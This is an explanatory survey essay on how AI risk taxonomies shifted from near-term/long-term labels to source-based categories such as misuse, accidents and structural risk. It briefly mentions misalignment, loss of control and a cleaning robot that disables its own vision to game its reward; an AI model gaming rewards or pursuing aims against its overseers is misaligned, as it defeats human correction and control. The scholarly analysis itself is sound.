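# Classifying AI risks by source instead of time horizon

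## The near-term/long-term split and the problems found in it

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have often sorted its risks by when they expect them. Near-term risks are problems that society already has or will have very soon, such as biased algorithms and the loss of privacy. Long-term risks would come with much more advanced systems, up to machines that people can no longer control. Many recent surveys, company policies and public reports instead sort risks by what would cause the harm, such as a person with bad intentions, a faulty system, or competitive pressure that nobody in particular controls. Critics had complained about the near-term/long-term split for years, and their complaints provide a standard for judging its replacements.

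### Two labels and two communities

Brundage gave an early definition of the labels in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, written in 2017 for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Short-term AI policy dealt with issues that society already faced: liability for driverless cars, fairly small-scale job losses, automated surveillance, and algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors in a program's output that disadvantage some groups. Long-term AI policy dealt with issues that would arise only, or far more strongly, once AI was much more advanced, such as safety risks and international instability connected with human-level AI or with superintelligence, meaning AI far above human ability.

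Brundage admitted that the distinction was "not very solid". Advanced AI might arrive sooner than many people expected, and the most severe economic effects might come later than the safety problems. If problems are classified by when they are expected to arrive, their labels have to change whenever the forecasts do, even if the problems stay the same.

The labels also came to describe groups of people. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the groups "presentists" and "futurists". He traced the futurists back to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks and avoided grander claims. Two developments revived the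 debate in the 2010s. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, began to yield major applications, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) led people to take the futurists seriously.

In the backlash that followed, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that worry about superintelligence distracted from discrimination in software already in use. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared concern about advanced AI to concern about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention. Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that AI that far away could deserve attention.

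Baum describes what motivated each side. Some futurists wanted to build a general intelligence. Others argued on ethical grounds that if all lives count equally, and future lives may far outnumber present ones, then even a small chance that AI will redirect civilisation deserves attention now. Presentists tended to distrust claims that nobody could test, and those who cared about social effects focused on existing systems. Baum noted the irony that the principle of equality that leads people to oppose racial bias also leads some futurists to set racial bias aside in favour of the far future. The factions therefore disagreed about ethics and evidence as well as timing. He proposed distinguishing instead between those who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who develop it for the benefit of society.

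The two communities still exist, but it is hard to say how far apart they are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled papers and authors by counting keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics, and examined who wrote together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one side, with separate rates of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. These three numbers are arithmetically consistent if the count excludes every collaboration involving an author with keywords from both lists. Such mixed authors make up 51% of the network, which consists of people with two or more papers. The evidence therefore supports two clusters of specialists with a large mixed population around them. The clusters are also defined by subject matter,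 since the keywords don't measure when anyone expects a harm.

### The case that the concerns are connected

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), who directed Cambridge research centres that worked on both kinds of question, called the division between the camps a mistake. They accepted that immediate concerns such as privacy and bias differ from less certain ones such as broad superhuman capabilities, but they rejected the belief that the two are unrelated. They argued in the abstract that research directions, policies and collaborations set up now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so those who care about the long term should attend to the present. People who work on present problems could in turn use the forecasting and contingency planning of those who focus on the long term.

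A critic from the futurist side summarised the article as three claims in *August 2019* (2019), a grant report by the Long-Term Future Fund, which is concerned with threats to humanity's future. First, if today's machine learning turns out to be the basis of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's), some design decisions made now will persist and affect its safety. Second, if researchers can foresee social changes such as the automation of driving, governments can prepare, for example by retraining lorry drivers. Third, norms and institutions built today will have effects for a long time. One of the article's examples was a firm rule that only a human may decide to kill, which could steer military AI towards assisting people instead of replacing them.

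The critic did not accept that this closed the gap. One objection was that a small effect on the far future gives no reason to treat unemployment or liability law as central to humanity's survival. Almost anything may have some such effect, the critic argued, quoting the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that the two sets of concerns are equally important because they are connected, but it does not refute the weaker claim that work on one can inform work on the other.

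Another objection was about definitions, and it weakened the near-term and long-term labels more than it weakened the article, because writers who knew the field well disagreed about where unemployment belonged. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had listed the wide-scale loss of jobs as a long-term concern, alongside loss of control over superhuman AI. The Long-Term Future Fund's critic thought it was a middle-term issue at most, and pointed out that the physicist Max Tegmark, whom the article cited on long-term issues, had explicitly called unemployment a short-term one. Brundage had classed small-scale job losses as near-term but suspected that the most severe economic effects might arrive after the safety problems.

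*Bridging the Gap* (2021) later made a more modest proposal, an "incompletely theorized agreement". This is a term from legal theory for an agreement on what to do among parties who still disagree about why. Such an agreement would not clarify what "near-term" and "long-term" meant, but the two communities could support the same policy without settling whose concerns come first.

### Four dimensions inside one distinction

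*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) compared published definitions and found that writers used the two terms for several things at once: when an issue arises, what technology it involves, how well anyone understands it, how many people it affects and how badly, and how long its consequences last. Often a single author used a different measure for each term. Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by date (society faces them today) and long-term issues by capability (they need much more advanced AI). An issue can therefore meet both definitions or neither. Automated surveillance meets both because it troubles people now and could grow far worse with better AI. A slow effect of present-day software that nobody will notice for twenty years meets neither.

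They concluded that, in practice, each label combines several characteristics. "Near-term" refers to present issues from current systems, with mostly immediate consequences of any size. "Long-term" refers to issues that arise far in the future from large advances in AI, with severe and very long-lasting consequences.

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that grouping researchers into near-term and long-term clusters did harm in two ways. First, it hides differences between people in the same cluster. A researcher may work on current systems because they feel a special duty to people alive today, believe advanced AI is too remote to predict, or think today's problems are as serious as any future ones. Second, it leads opponents to misunderstand what they disagree about. Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon. But Dafoe and Russell pointed out that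 Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger now.

They replaced the single distinction with four dimensions: capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity. The table shows the choice each one describes and applies it to an invented case, a bank whose scoring program wrongly rates people from one district as poor credit risks.

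| Dimension | The choice it describes | The biased credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems, or much more advanced ones | Near: the program is ordinary software |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society, or effects much further into the future | Both: refused loans now, a wider gap in wealth decades later |
| Certainty | Well-understood issues, or uncertain and speculative ones | Both: auditors can count the refusals but must guess at the later gap |
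| Extremity | Effects at all scales, or mainly the very large ones | Depends on whether one bank does this or most of them |

Prunkl and Whittlestone treat all four dimensions as matters of degree and grant that they are partly dependent, since anyone who looks for very large effects may have to accept more speculation. Capabilities and impacts are two possible meanings of "near" and "long" as words about time. Certainty and extremity have little to do with time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone regard them as motives, since some people choose a problem because they understand it and others because the stakes are enormous. Ng's remark about Mars is an example. He complained that nobody could work productively on so uncertain a problem, which is a claim about certainty and about our power to influence the future.

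They also found moral and factual disagreements behind these motives. The moral ones concern whether we owe more to the living than to later generations, and whether we should help the worst off before others. The factual ones concern how fast AI will advance and how badly a loss of privacy would damage society in the long run. Choosing between "near" and "long" doesn't determine someone's position on any of these questions.

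They plotted capabilities against impacts and could then place whole institutions on the chart. The AI Now Institute in New York was in one corner because it studied the present effects of present systems. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI dealt mostly with distant effects, from systems at every level of ability. The two authors placed most of their own work in a region that the old labels obscure, the medium- and long-term effects of AI that exists now or soon will. They said they had chosen this area because others neglected it.

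Their fix leaves one ambiguity. Their opening list of confusions separates when an issue arises from how long its consequences last, but the impacts dimension covers both. The impact of the biased credit score begins immediately and ends much later, so calling it "near" or "far" requires saying whether one means its start or its end.

### How a near-term concern becomes a distant one

Prunkl and Whittlestone only ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. The credit example shows how they could, even without any advance in AI. Suppose the bank refuses mortgages to families who would have repaid them. Those families build up no property, and their children start adult life with less. The bank later trains a new program on the records of that poorer generation, and this time the data seem to justify the low scores.

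*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, a short essay from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, describes the same danger on a larger scale, where bias, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together entrench discrimination and lock in far greater global inequality. The essay connects this with the Collingridge dilemma in technology policy, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is young, and by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them. Work on present harms tends to come after the damage, as concern about biased parole scores did, while work on human-level AI is too abstract to guide many decisions today. The essay therefore recommends attention to the next five to fifteen years.

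The lending example offers a plausible mechanism, which is enough to show that a concern can be near in one respect and far in another, but not that biased lending will in fact shape the distant future. Baum thought present cases of racial bias might have limited long-term effect, especially compared with a transformative AI. Someone who takes "long-term" to mean several decades will find the example persuasive, whereas someone who takes it to mean thousands of years will want to know why later generations could not undo the damage.

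### Hazard, harm, risk and source

As a remedy, Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to say which dimension they meant, state their assumptions, and find out what those with other priorities actually believed. Sorting by source provides a new set of categories for risks, which they did not offer. It also requires distinguishing a few terms that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech.

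A hazard is something that can cause damage, and a harm is the damage done. The bank's skewed program is a hazard from the first day it is used, and the harm occurs when a family that would have repaid a loan does not get one. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The source of a risk is whatever causes the harm.

A source-based taxonomy groups risks by what causes them rather than by when they are expected. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists several such schemes, including one that divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment means that the system pursues aims that conflict with those of its developers or users, and a mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing it. Structural risks come from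 incentives, competition or the interaction of many parties, with no single person or system at fault. The misuse category, for example, includes both a fraudulent email that a criminal writes with today's software and a weapon that someone might design with a far more capable system. Schemes of this type existed before 2020, so they were not simply a response to Prunkl and Whittlestone.

Classifying harms by source is difficult because they rarely have one cause. The bank's program may be biased because old lending records were biased, because its developers did not test it, or because rival banks were cutting costs and nobody wanted to pay for a slower method. These explanations can all be true, and each suggests a different category. A taxonomy by source therefore needs a rule for deciding which cause determines the category.

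### Four questions for a replacement

The complaints against the old split can be turned into four questions to ask of any scheme that takes its place.

1. Does it separate the four dimensions? Removing dates from the headings is not enough. If one category in practice holds only speculative, enormous harms from advanced AI, and another only familiar harms from current products, the old clusters have returned under new names.

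2. Does it have room for both communities' concerns? Biased lending needs a proper place in the scheme, and so does loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A leftover category for whatever the designers did not have in mind would hardly count.

3. Can two people apply it and agree? Unemployment defeated the old labels on this point. The fair test is to give the same case to two readers who know the definitions and see whether they choose the same category.

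4. Does it leave open which risks matter most? Sorting and ranking are separate tasks, and "near-term" and "long-term" confused them, because each side heard its own label as a reason for priority. The argument from time is still in use: *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records two speakers who held that a distant danger is less urgent. A scheme can keep the tasks apart. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity and likelihood of risks whose names and descriptions came from an existing taxonomy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) orders risks by scope and severity as a step of its own, although it does so partly to tell what needs immediate attention from what needs longer-term preparation, and there the time horizon comes back in.

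## Accidents, misuse and structure: the three-way division of 2019

Before 2019, people who sorted AI risks by source mostly used two categories, accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when people give a machine-learning system the wrong objective, take too little care over how it learns, or make other mistakes in building it. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Automated hacking, drone attacks and targeted propaganda all qualify.

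Amodei and colleagues thought they could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and expected their work to help with both short-term and long-term risks. Brundage and colleagues limited their report to AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. They also left out mass unemployment and other indirect harms, as well as harms that arise between parties with no malicious intent, such as rival developers who neglect safety to get ahead. They called these threats urgent but beyond their scope. Allan Dafoe, one of the report's 26 authors, addressed them a year later.

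### The last step in the causal chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, agreed that the categories of accident and misuse had been useful but thought they missed a great deal. Both draw attention to the last step before a harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system goes wrong. Policy then concentrates on that step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. Often the chain of causes is much longer, and governments could intervene earlier in it.

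Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. Railway timetables interlocked, so a country that wanted to mobilise its army had to do it quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a very large war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example is only meant to show that a technology can contribute to a disaster even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

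Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained the difference in terms of what would have to change. Someone who thinks about misuse wants to change a malicious person's motives or deny them access to the technology. Someone who thinks about accidents wants a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, changing one agent's behaviour would make harm much less likely. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would make little difference. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than who set it off.

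A taxonomy by source needs a rule for classifying harms with several causes, and the three-way division comes close to providing one. If one party could have prevented a harm by acting differently, the harm is misuse if that party intended it and an accident if not. If no single party could have prevented it, the harm is structural. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to add structural questions to the ones they already asked about misuse and accidents, and did not propose the division as a way of sorting cases.

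### How AI and its environment affect each other

One of those questions is how AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. The example that analysts had worked out best was nuclear deterrence. A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so it doesn't need to fire first and its enemies have little to gain from attacking it. AI might weaken deterrence by improving data collection and analysis, so that a rival could track missiles and submarines that used to be safe. A government that feared for its weapons would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even if no AI weapons were used in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was.

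They saw a similar danger in computer security, where AI may help attackers more than defenders and so give states more reason to break into each other's networks in advance. Their economic examples were monopolies (if AI favours large companies), job losses (if it makes machines a more attractive substitute for workers) and erosion of privacy (if it makes personal data easier to collect and sell).

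The influence also runs the other way, from the environment to AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that more and better engineers might have helped, but that the pressures on them also had to change.

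Within a country, legislatures and courts can impose the same rules on every company, but no authority can do the same for countries. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected the United States to build fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries built them and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed. Anyone who reasons this way could deploy the weapons even knowing that they are prone to accidents.

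The structural perspective made it possible to classify unemployment without forecasting when it would occur. Writers who used the old labels had disagreed about whether it was a near-term or a long-term problem, and Brundage and colleagues had excluded it. Algorithmic bias, the problem that most troubled one of the two research communities, still had no agreed category, although nobody disputed that it was real. Amodei and colleagues listed fairness as a separate problem that might overlap with accidents, Brundage and colleagues called algorithmic bias an unintentional form of misuse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe called it accidental. It would also be structural if a bank kept a biased scoring program because its competitors' programs were just as cheap.

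### A perspective or a category

Others soon treated structure as a third type of risk. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019), published nine months after the article, described "systemic risks" that stem from neither accidents nor malicious use, and cited the race to develop AI as one of them. By 2022 the three terms could appear together without explanation. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) listed accident, misuse and structural risks and added that organisations developing and deploying AI need to manage them. This expectation fits structural risks poorly, because a single organisation can do less about them than about the other two by changing its own behaviour.

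Sam Clarke of the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote a forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), with Jess Whittlestone, who had earlier helped to break the near-term/long-term distinction into four dimensions. They tried to clarify the term "structural risk" because they had noticed people using it for different ideas and had themselves become unsure where the category ended.

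They answered that structure is first of all a perspective, from which one asks how incentives make people, including competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to do things that result in harm. Because this question applies to any risk, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, or how much effort structural risk deserves compared with accidents. One can instead ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and whether changing them would reduce it more than some other measure would.

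Clarke and Whittlestone still found it useful to separate two groups of cases, which match the two directions of influence in the 2019 article:

- "AI risks with structural causes" include the Uber crash. They also include the spread of language models that researchers publish for the sake of their reputation and that other people then use to produce misinformation.
- "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include nuclear war after AI has weakened deterrence, and the loss of privacy once AI has made surveillance more rewarding.

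The two writers pointed out that both groups overlap with the older categories. The Uber crash could also count as an accident and the misinformation as misuse. Only some of their examples fall outside both older categories. In one, companies and armies hand more and more control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind, which could happen without anyone being malicious or incompetent.

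A reader objected in the comments that the Uber crash was not simply an accident, because the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. Clarke replied that he had never meant it was only an accident, and that by then he thought the categories mostly introduced "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". When something goes wrong, the reason may be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of them. People could call a harm misuse if it came mostly from malice, an accident if mostly from incompetence, and structural if mostly from incentives, but Clarke thought it unclear what "mostly" meant.

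The word "mostly" is a problem because causes don't always divide into shares. Suppose the Uber engineers would have left the brake on without commercial pressure, and other engineers would have left it on despite the pressure. Then the crash required both the pressure and their decision to turn the brake off, and it makes no sense to say that either caused 60% of it. An analyst can still classify the crash by the cause that is easiest to change, or by the one that most deserves blame, but these rules may lead to different categories.

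### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger thought that the original division into accidents and misuse was harmful. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) concerns existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk that AI destroys humanity or ruins its future. Krueger expected companies to deploy AI recklessly, with too little regard for the harm to everyone else, as he would expect with any technology of this kind in the absence of regulation. He thought that calling a resulting catastrophe an "accident" would absolve the people responsible, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did.

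Krueger also objected to "misuse", because it suggests a villain who set out to cause the catastrophe. He wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. Neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes such a person. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident." He later added that he objected less to the two words than to the assumption that every risk must be one or the other.

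Krueger believed that the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change, and he recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer. But Clarke and Whittlestone had warned in that post against such claims about proportions. Krueger's claim makes sense only if structural risks are defined as those in which incentives are especially important. Clarke and Whittlestone allowed this definition, provided that people state that they are using it and accept that its boundaries are vague.

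Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that when a company has released a product, "accident" sounds more like an accusation than an excuse. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents, and they blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" suggested that no particular person or organisation had done wrong. He agreed with Krueger that outside product releases, "accident" does convey a lack of blame. Krueger thought Shah had made a good point, but still worried that people would conclude that developers only had to be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

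Usage supports both of them. Olivier Coutu, another participant in the discussion, wrote that road-safety specialists were giving up the word "accident", which to him suggests that the driver should not be blamed. Steven Byrnes replied that the US presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. The term is neutral in systems safety, the branch of engineering that studies how whole organisations and machines fail. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), for example, groups accidents with losses and mishaps as undesired outcomes, and distinguishes these from the hazards that can lead to them.

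*The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, defines accidents much as Krueger feared, as happening even though developers have good intentions and follow reasonable safety practices. One of its examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a seal failed, killing seven people. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in such cold weather, so it is doubtful that the example fits the definition. Under this definition, a developer who ignored reasonable safety practices without meaning to hurt anyone would have caused neither an accident nor misuse. Amodei and colleagues avoided this gap in 2016 by explicitly including carelessness about the learning process in their definition. Under that original definition, Shah was right that an accident can be somebody's fault.

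Byrnes wanted to keep a word like this for a practical reason. Newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that a bad person will order it to, and he needed a term for cases where the people who switch the system on don't want that. Rob Bensinger, also in the discussion, suggested a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become a dictator with the help of an AI but cannot make it pursue their aims, the result counts as an accident, because what they wanted no longer matters. The rule is usable and requires no judgement about negligence.

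Byrnes accepted that the division into accidents and misuse does not cover everything. He imagined two countries that each order an advanced AI to win a war, and the fighting kills everyone. He would not call this an accident, because the systems did what the generals asked, and he did not want to call either side's conduct misuse. He agreed with Krueger that the two categories were a poor way to divide up existential risk.

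### The Uber crash under each definition

Krueger's reasoning implies that the Uber crash was not an accident, because the engineers accepted a danger they knew or should have known about. It was not misuse either, since none of them wanted anybody to die. In Shah's usage, it was an accident for which people can blame Uber. Krueger and Shah could agree on every fact and on who was at fault, and would differ only about what the word "accident" suggests to an audience.

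The definitions are harder to apply. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define accidents as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The car did not brake because engineers had deliberately disabled the brake. The death therefore counts as an accident if "unintended" refers to the result, but not if it refers to the car's behaviour.

Whether the crash was structural depends on the definition used. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) defines structural risks as those that stem from interactions between parts of the surrounding system, such as the rules that shape people's incentives. The pressure on Uber's engineers easily meets that description. But under Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a harm is not structural if a change in one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. The crash was not structural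 by this definition, because a working brake would have prevented it.

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between an event and a risk. The death in 2018 depended on what one team did with a brake, but the risk that some company's self-driving car will kill somebody in this way depends much less on that team, because other engineers under the same pressure may well make the same choice. It is therefore reasonable for an investigator explaining the death to call it an accident, and for a regulator trying to prevent the next one to call the problem structural.

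The reader who objected to Clarke's description of the crash proposed using legal degrees of culpability instead. The table applies them to the decision about the brake.

| Degree | State of mind | What it would mean at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants the harm | The engineers turned off the brake in order to hurt someone |
| Oblique intent | Knows that the harm will follow, but wants something else | They knew the car would hit someone and only cared how it performed |
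| Recklessness | Knows that the harm may follow | They saw the danger and took the chance |
| Negligence | Should know that the harm may follow | They missed a danger that careful engineers would have seen |
| Accident | Has no reasonable way to foresee the harm | Nobody could have expected the decision to be dangerous |

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account points to recklessness or negligence. The scale is therefore more specific than the word "accident", and it places Krueger's selfish risk-taker between the innocent engineer and the villain. To apply it, though, an investigator has to find out what people knew at the time. The scale also leaves out the commercial pressure, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe most wanted policymakers to notice.

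Some failures may not even involve negligence. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that the way organisations work may make AI companies prone to drift towards failure, even if they complete every safety procedure. The argument is based on a pattern found in three earlier technological disasters, so its strength depends on how closely AI companies resemble the organisations involved. If it is correct, it would often be impossible to find a guilty person, and finding one would not prevent a repetition.

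### Kilian's subdivision of structural risk

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) divided structural risk into three groups. He adapted two from Clarke and added a third for cycles that make matters steadily worse, because he thought these were especially likely to lead to escalation.

"Antecedent structural causes" are social conditions that lead to a dangerous use or release of AI. For instance, norms of openness among programmers may lead a developer to publish a powerful model that hostile states can then adapt. "Antecedent AI system causes" begin with the technology. Kilian argues that recommendation algorithms on social media have pushed users towards more extreme content and helped to polarise politics. In "deleterious feedback loops", effects strengthen their own causes. For example, a company rushes its product to stay ahead of competitors, its government invests in AI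 for national security, a rival government responds, and the company faces even more pressure to rush.

These descriptions are clear enough, but some of Kilian's examples fit more than one. One of his examples of structural causes is a company that releases an unsafe model because of a technological race, yet he also uses this race, with companies cutting corners on safety, to introduce feedback loops. He describes the effect of social media algorithms as a feedback loop too, although he lists it under AI system causes. Since he says that all structural risks involve such loops, a reader cannot use them to decide which group a case belongs to. He also lists the use of AI to design a biological weapon under AI system causes, though anyone working with the older categories would call it misuse.

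Kilian called his classification "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because each interaction sets off others, and he granted that structural risks are hard to separate and clearer as a perspective. Clarke and Whittlestone had reached the same conclusion two years earlier. In the Uber case, a reader who stops at the pressure on the engineers will find a structural cause, while one who also asks whether Uber's progress put the same pressure on its competitors will find a feedback loop. The subdivision therefore doesn't make structural risk easier to apply as a category, because two readers who agree about the facts can still stop at different points in the causal chain.

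Kilian's account of structural risks may be more useful to someone looking for a place to intervene. It names three forces behind these risks (trust, power and incentives) and follows them from individuals and companies up to states and the whole world. A company that skips safety tests under market pressure and a government that puts untested AI into its weapons because it distrusts a rival are both taking part in a race. A national regulator could restrain the company, but the government would probably need some assurance about its rival before holding back.

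Kilian's case for working on structural risk still appeals to time. He calls the combination of technology and social forces, such as geopolitical races, "a more pressing and near-term challenge" to international security than bad actors and accidents. He also accepts that structural risk is very hard to measure, and proposes an index of indirect signs: how fast AI spreads, how far businesses and armed forces adopt it, whether governments and companies put safety policies into practice, and how much people depend on it. Such an index could show that conditions in one country were becoming more dangerous than in another, though he says it would not quantify any specific risk.

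## Academic surveys of 2021–2023: language-model harms and catastrophic risks

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published surveys that catalogued AI risks in more detail than the division into accidents, misuse and structure. Neither that division nor the surveys grouped risks by when they might occur. Some surveys covered the harms of language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Others covered catastrophes and harms to whole societies. The surveys treat the same case very differently, such as an automated hiring system that disadvantages one group across a whole industry.

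### Six areas of harm from language models

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, described 21 risks in six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). For each area, they named the types of harm and a mechanism that produces them.

| Area | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reflects unjust or abusive language in its training data | A model links a religion with terrorism |
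| Information hazards | The model's output reveals private or dangerous facts that its training data contain or imply | A model prints a stranger's phone number |
| Misinformation harms | The model assigns a high probability to false or misleading statements | A patient takes the wrong dose of a medicine |
| Malicious uses | People intentionally use the model to cause harm | A criminal writes personalised scam messages |
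| Human-computer interaction harms | The user holds a conversation with the program | A user trusts a human-sounding program too much |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Monotonous jobs replace better ones |

The names of the areas mix harms, such as discrimination, with sources, such as malicious use. But when a harm could belong to two areas, the mechanism usually determines which one it falls under. A false news story counts as misinformation if the model got the facts wrong, and as malicious use if somebody requested the story to deceive the public. Sexist stereotypes count as discrimination if the model learned them from its training text, but come under human-computer interaction if they result from product design, as when a company gives its digital assistant a woman's name and a submissive manner. The scheme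 is therefore closer to a source-based taxonomy than its headings suggest.

### Where the risks originate

Weidinger and colleagues also traced the risks to points in a model's development and use. Discrimination and leaks of private information begin with the choice of training data. Environmental damage depends largely on the size of the model and the computation it needs. Malicious use begins with a person's intentions, although designers influence which uses a model suits.

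Misinformation has a less obvious origin, because removing every false sentence from the training data would not prevent it. In *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a shorter conference version, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) explained that a language model learns how likely a sequence of words is, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. The phrase "pigs fly" may occur often in a collection of texts, and "birds can fly" looks almost the same as "birds cannot fly". Other sentences are true only at certain times or when certain people say them, and the training text often lacks that context.

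Some risks have more than one source. A model can leak a phone number only if the number was in its training data and the model is prone to repeat what it has memorised. Developers can remove the number before training or use a training method that limits how much the model can reveal about any one person.

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind warned in 2021 that the origin of a risk does not determine the best remedy. A measure further downstream may be easier, and some problems need several measures at once. Misinformation originates partly in the way models learn, but they thought that policymakers and civil society would also have to make public debate more resilient. Remedies can also cause harm, as when methods for reducing abusive output biased models against marginalised groups. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had distinguished accidents, misuse and structure partly by what would have to change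 to prevent a harm, whereas Weidinger and colleagues treated a risk's origin and its remedy as separate questions.

### Observed and anticipated risks

The DeepMind researchers marked each risk as observed or anticipated, though they put no dates in their headings. In the 2022 paper, "observed" means that there is already evidence of the risk in language models, and "anticipated" means that nobody has observed it yet but it seems likely enough to deserve attention. They identified the risks in workshops at DeepMind, where researchers from several disciplines tried to foresee problems, and then reviewed the literature to find risks they had missed.

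The text describes ten observed risks and ten anticipated ones, although the abstract counts 21. All the discrimination risks were observed. For instance, one test found that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 associated "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Among malicious uses, only cheaper and more effective disinformation was observed, while scams, help with cyberattacks and illegitimate surveillance were anticipated.

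These labels are more about certainty, one of the four dimensions that Prunkl and Whittlestone had separated, than about time. But like "near-term" and "long-term", they go out of date. Weidinger and colleagues expected many anticipated risks to become observed ones. They moved one risk in the opposite direction, changing unequal access to the benefits of language models from observed in 2021 to anticipated in 2022. This was probably because the definition of an observed risk requires evidence from language models themselves. Unequal access is well documented for almost every new technology, but that evidence is not specific to language models.

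The labels also affect how much attention a risk receives. The 2022 paper discusses evidence and remedies for each observed risk and describes the anticipated ones more briefly. This is reasonable for risks with little evidence, but it means that sorting the risks partly ranks them.

Unemployment, which did not fit the old labels, is easier to place in this scheme because it belongs with the environmental and socioeconomic harms regardless of when it might occur. The forecast appears separately, in the label "anticipated" and in the accompanying text, where the researchers judged widespread unemployment relatively unlikely in the short to medium term. They were more concerned that automation would create few highly paid jobs and many poorly paid ones, such as moderating a model's output.

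The scheme didn't need a time axis partly because it excluded long-term risks. In 2021 the researchers left out superintelligence and any risk they expected to depend on capabilities several years away. In 2022 they covered only the best language models of the day and referred readers to other work on more advanced systems. As a result, neither version covered loss of control.

### From text to other media, and from models to society

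Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, extended the scheme to programs that produce images, audio and video. They thought the broad areas of risk stayed the same but harm could take new forms. For example, the caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people. A test that examines the text and the image separately would miss the difference.

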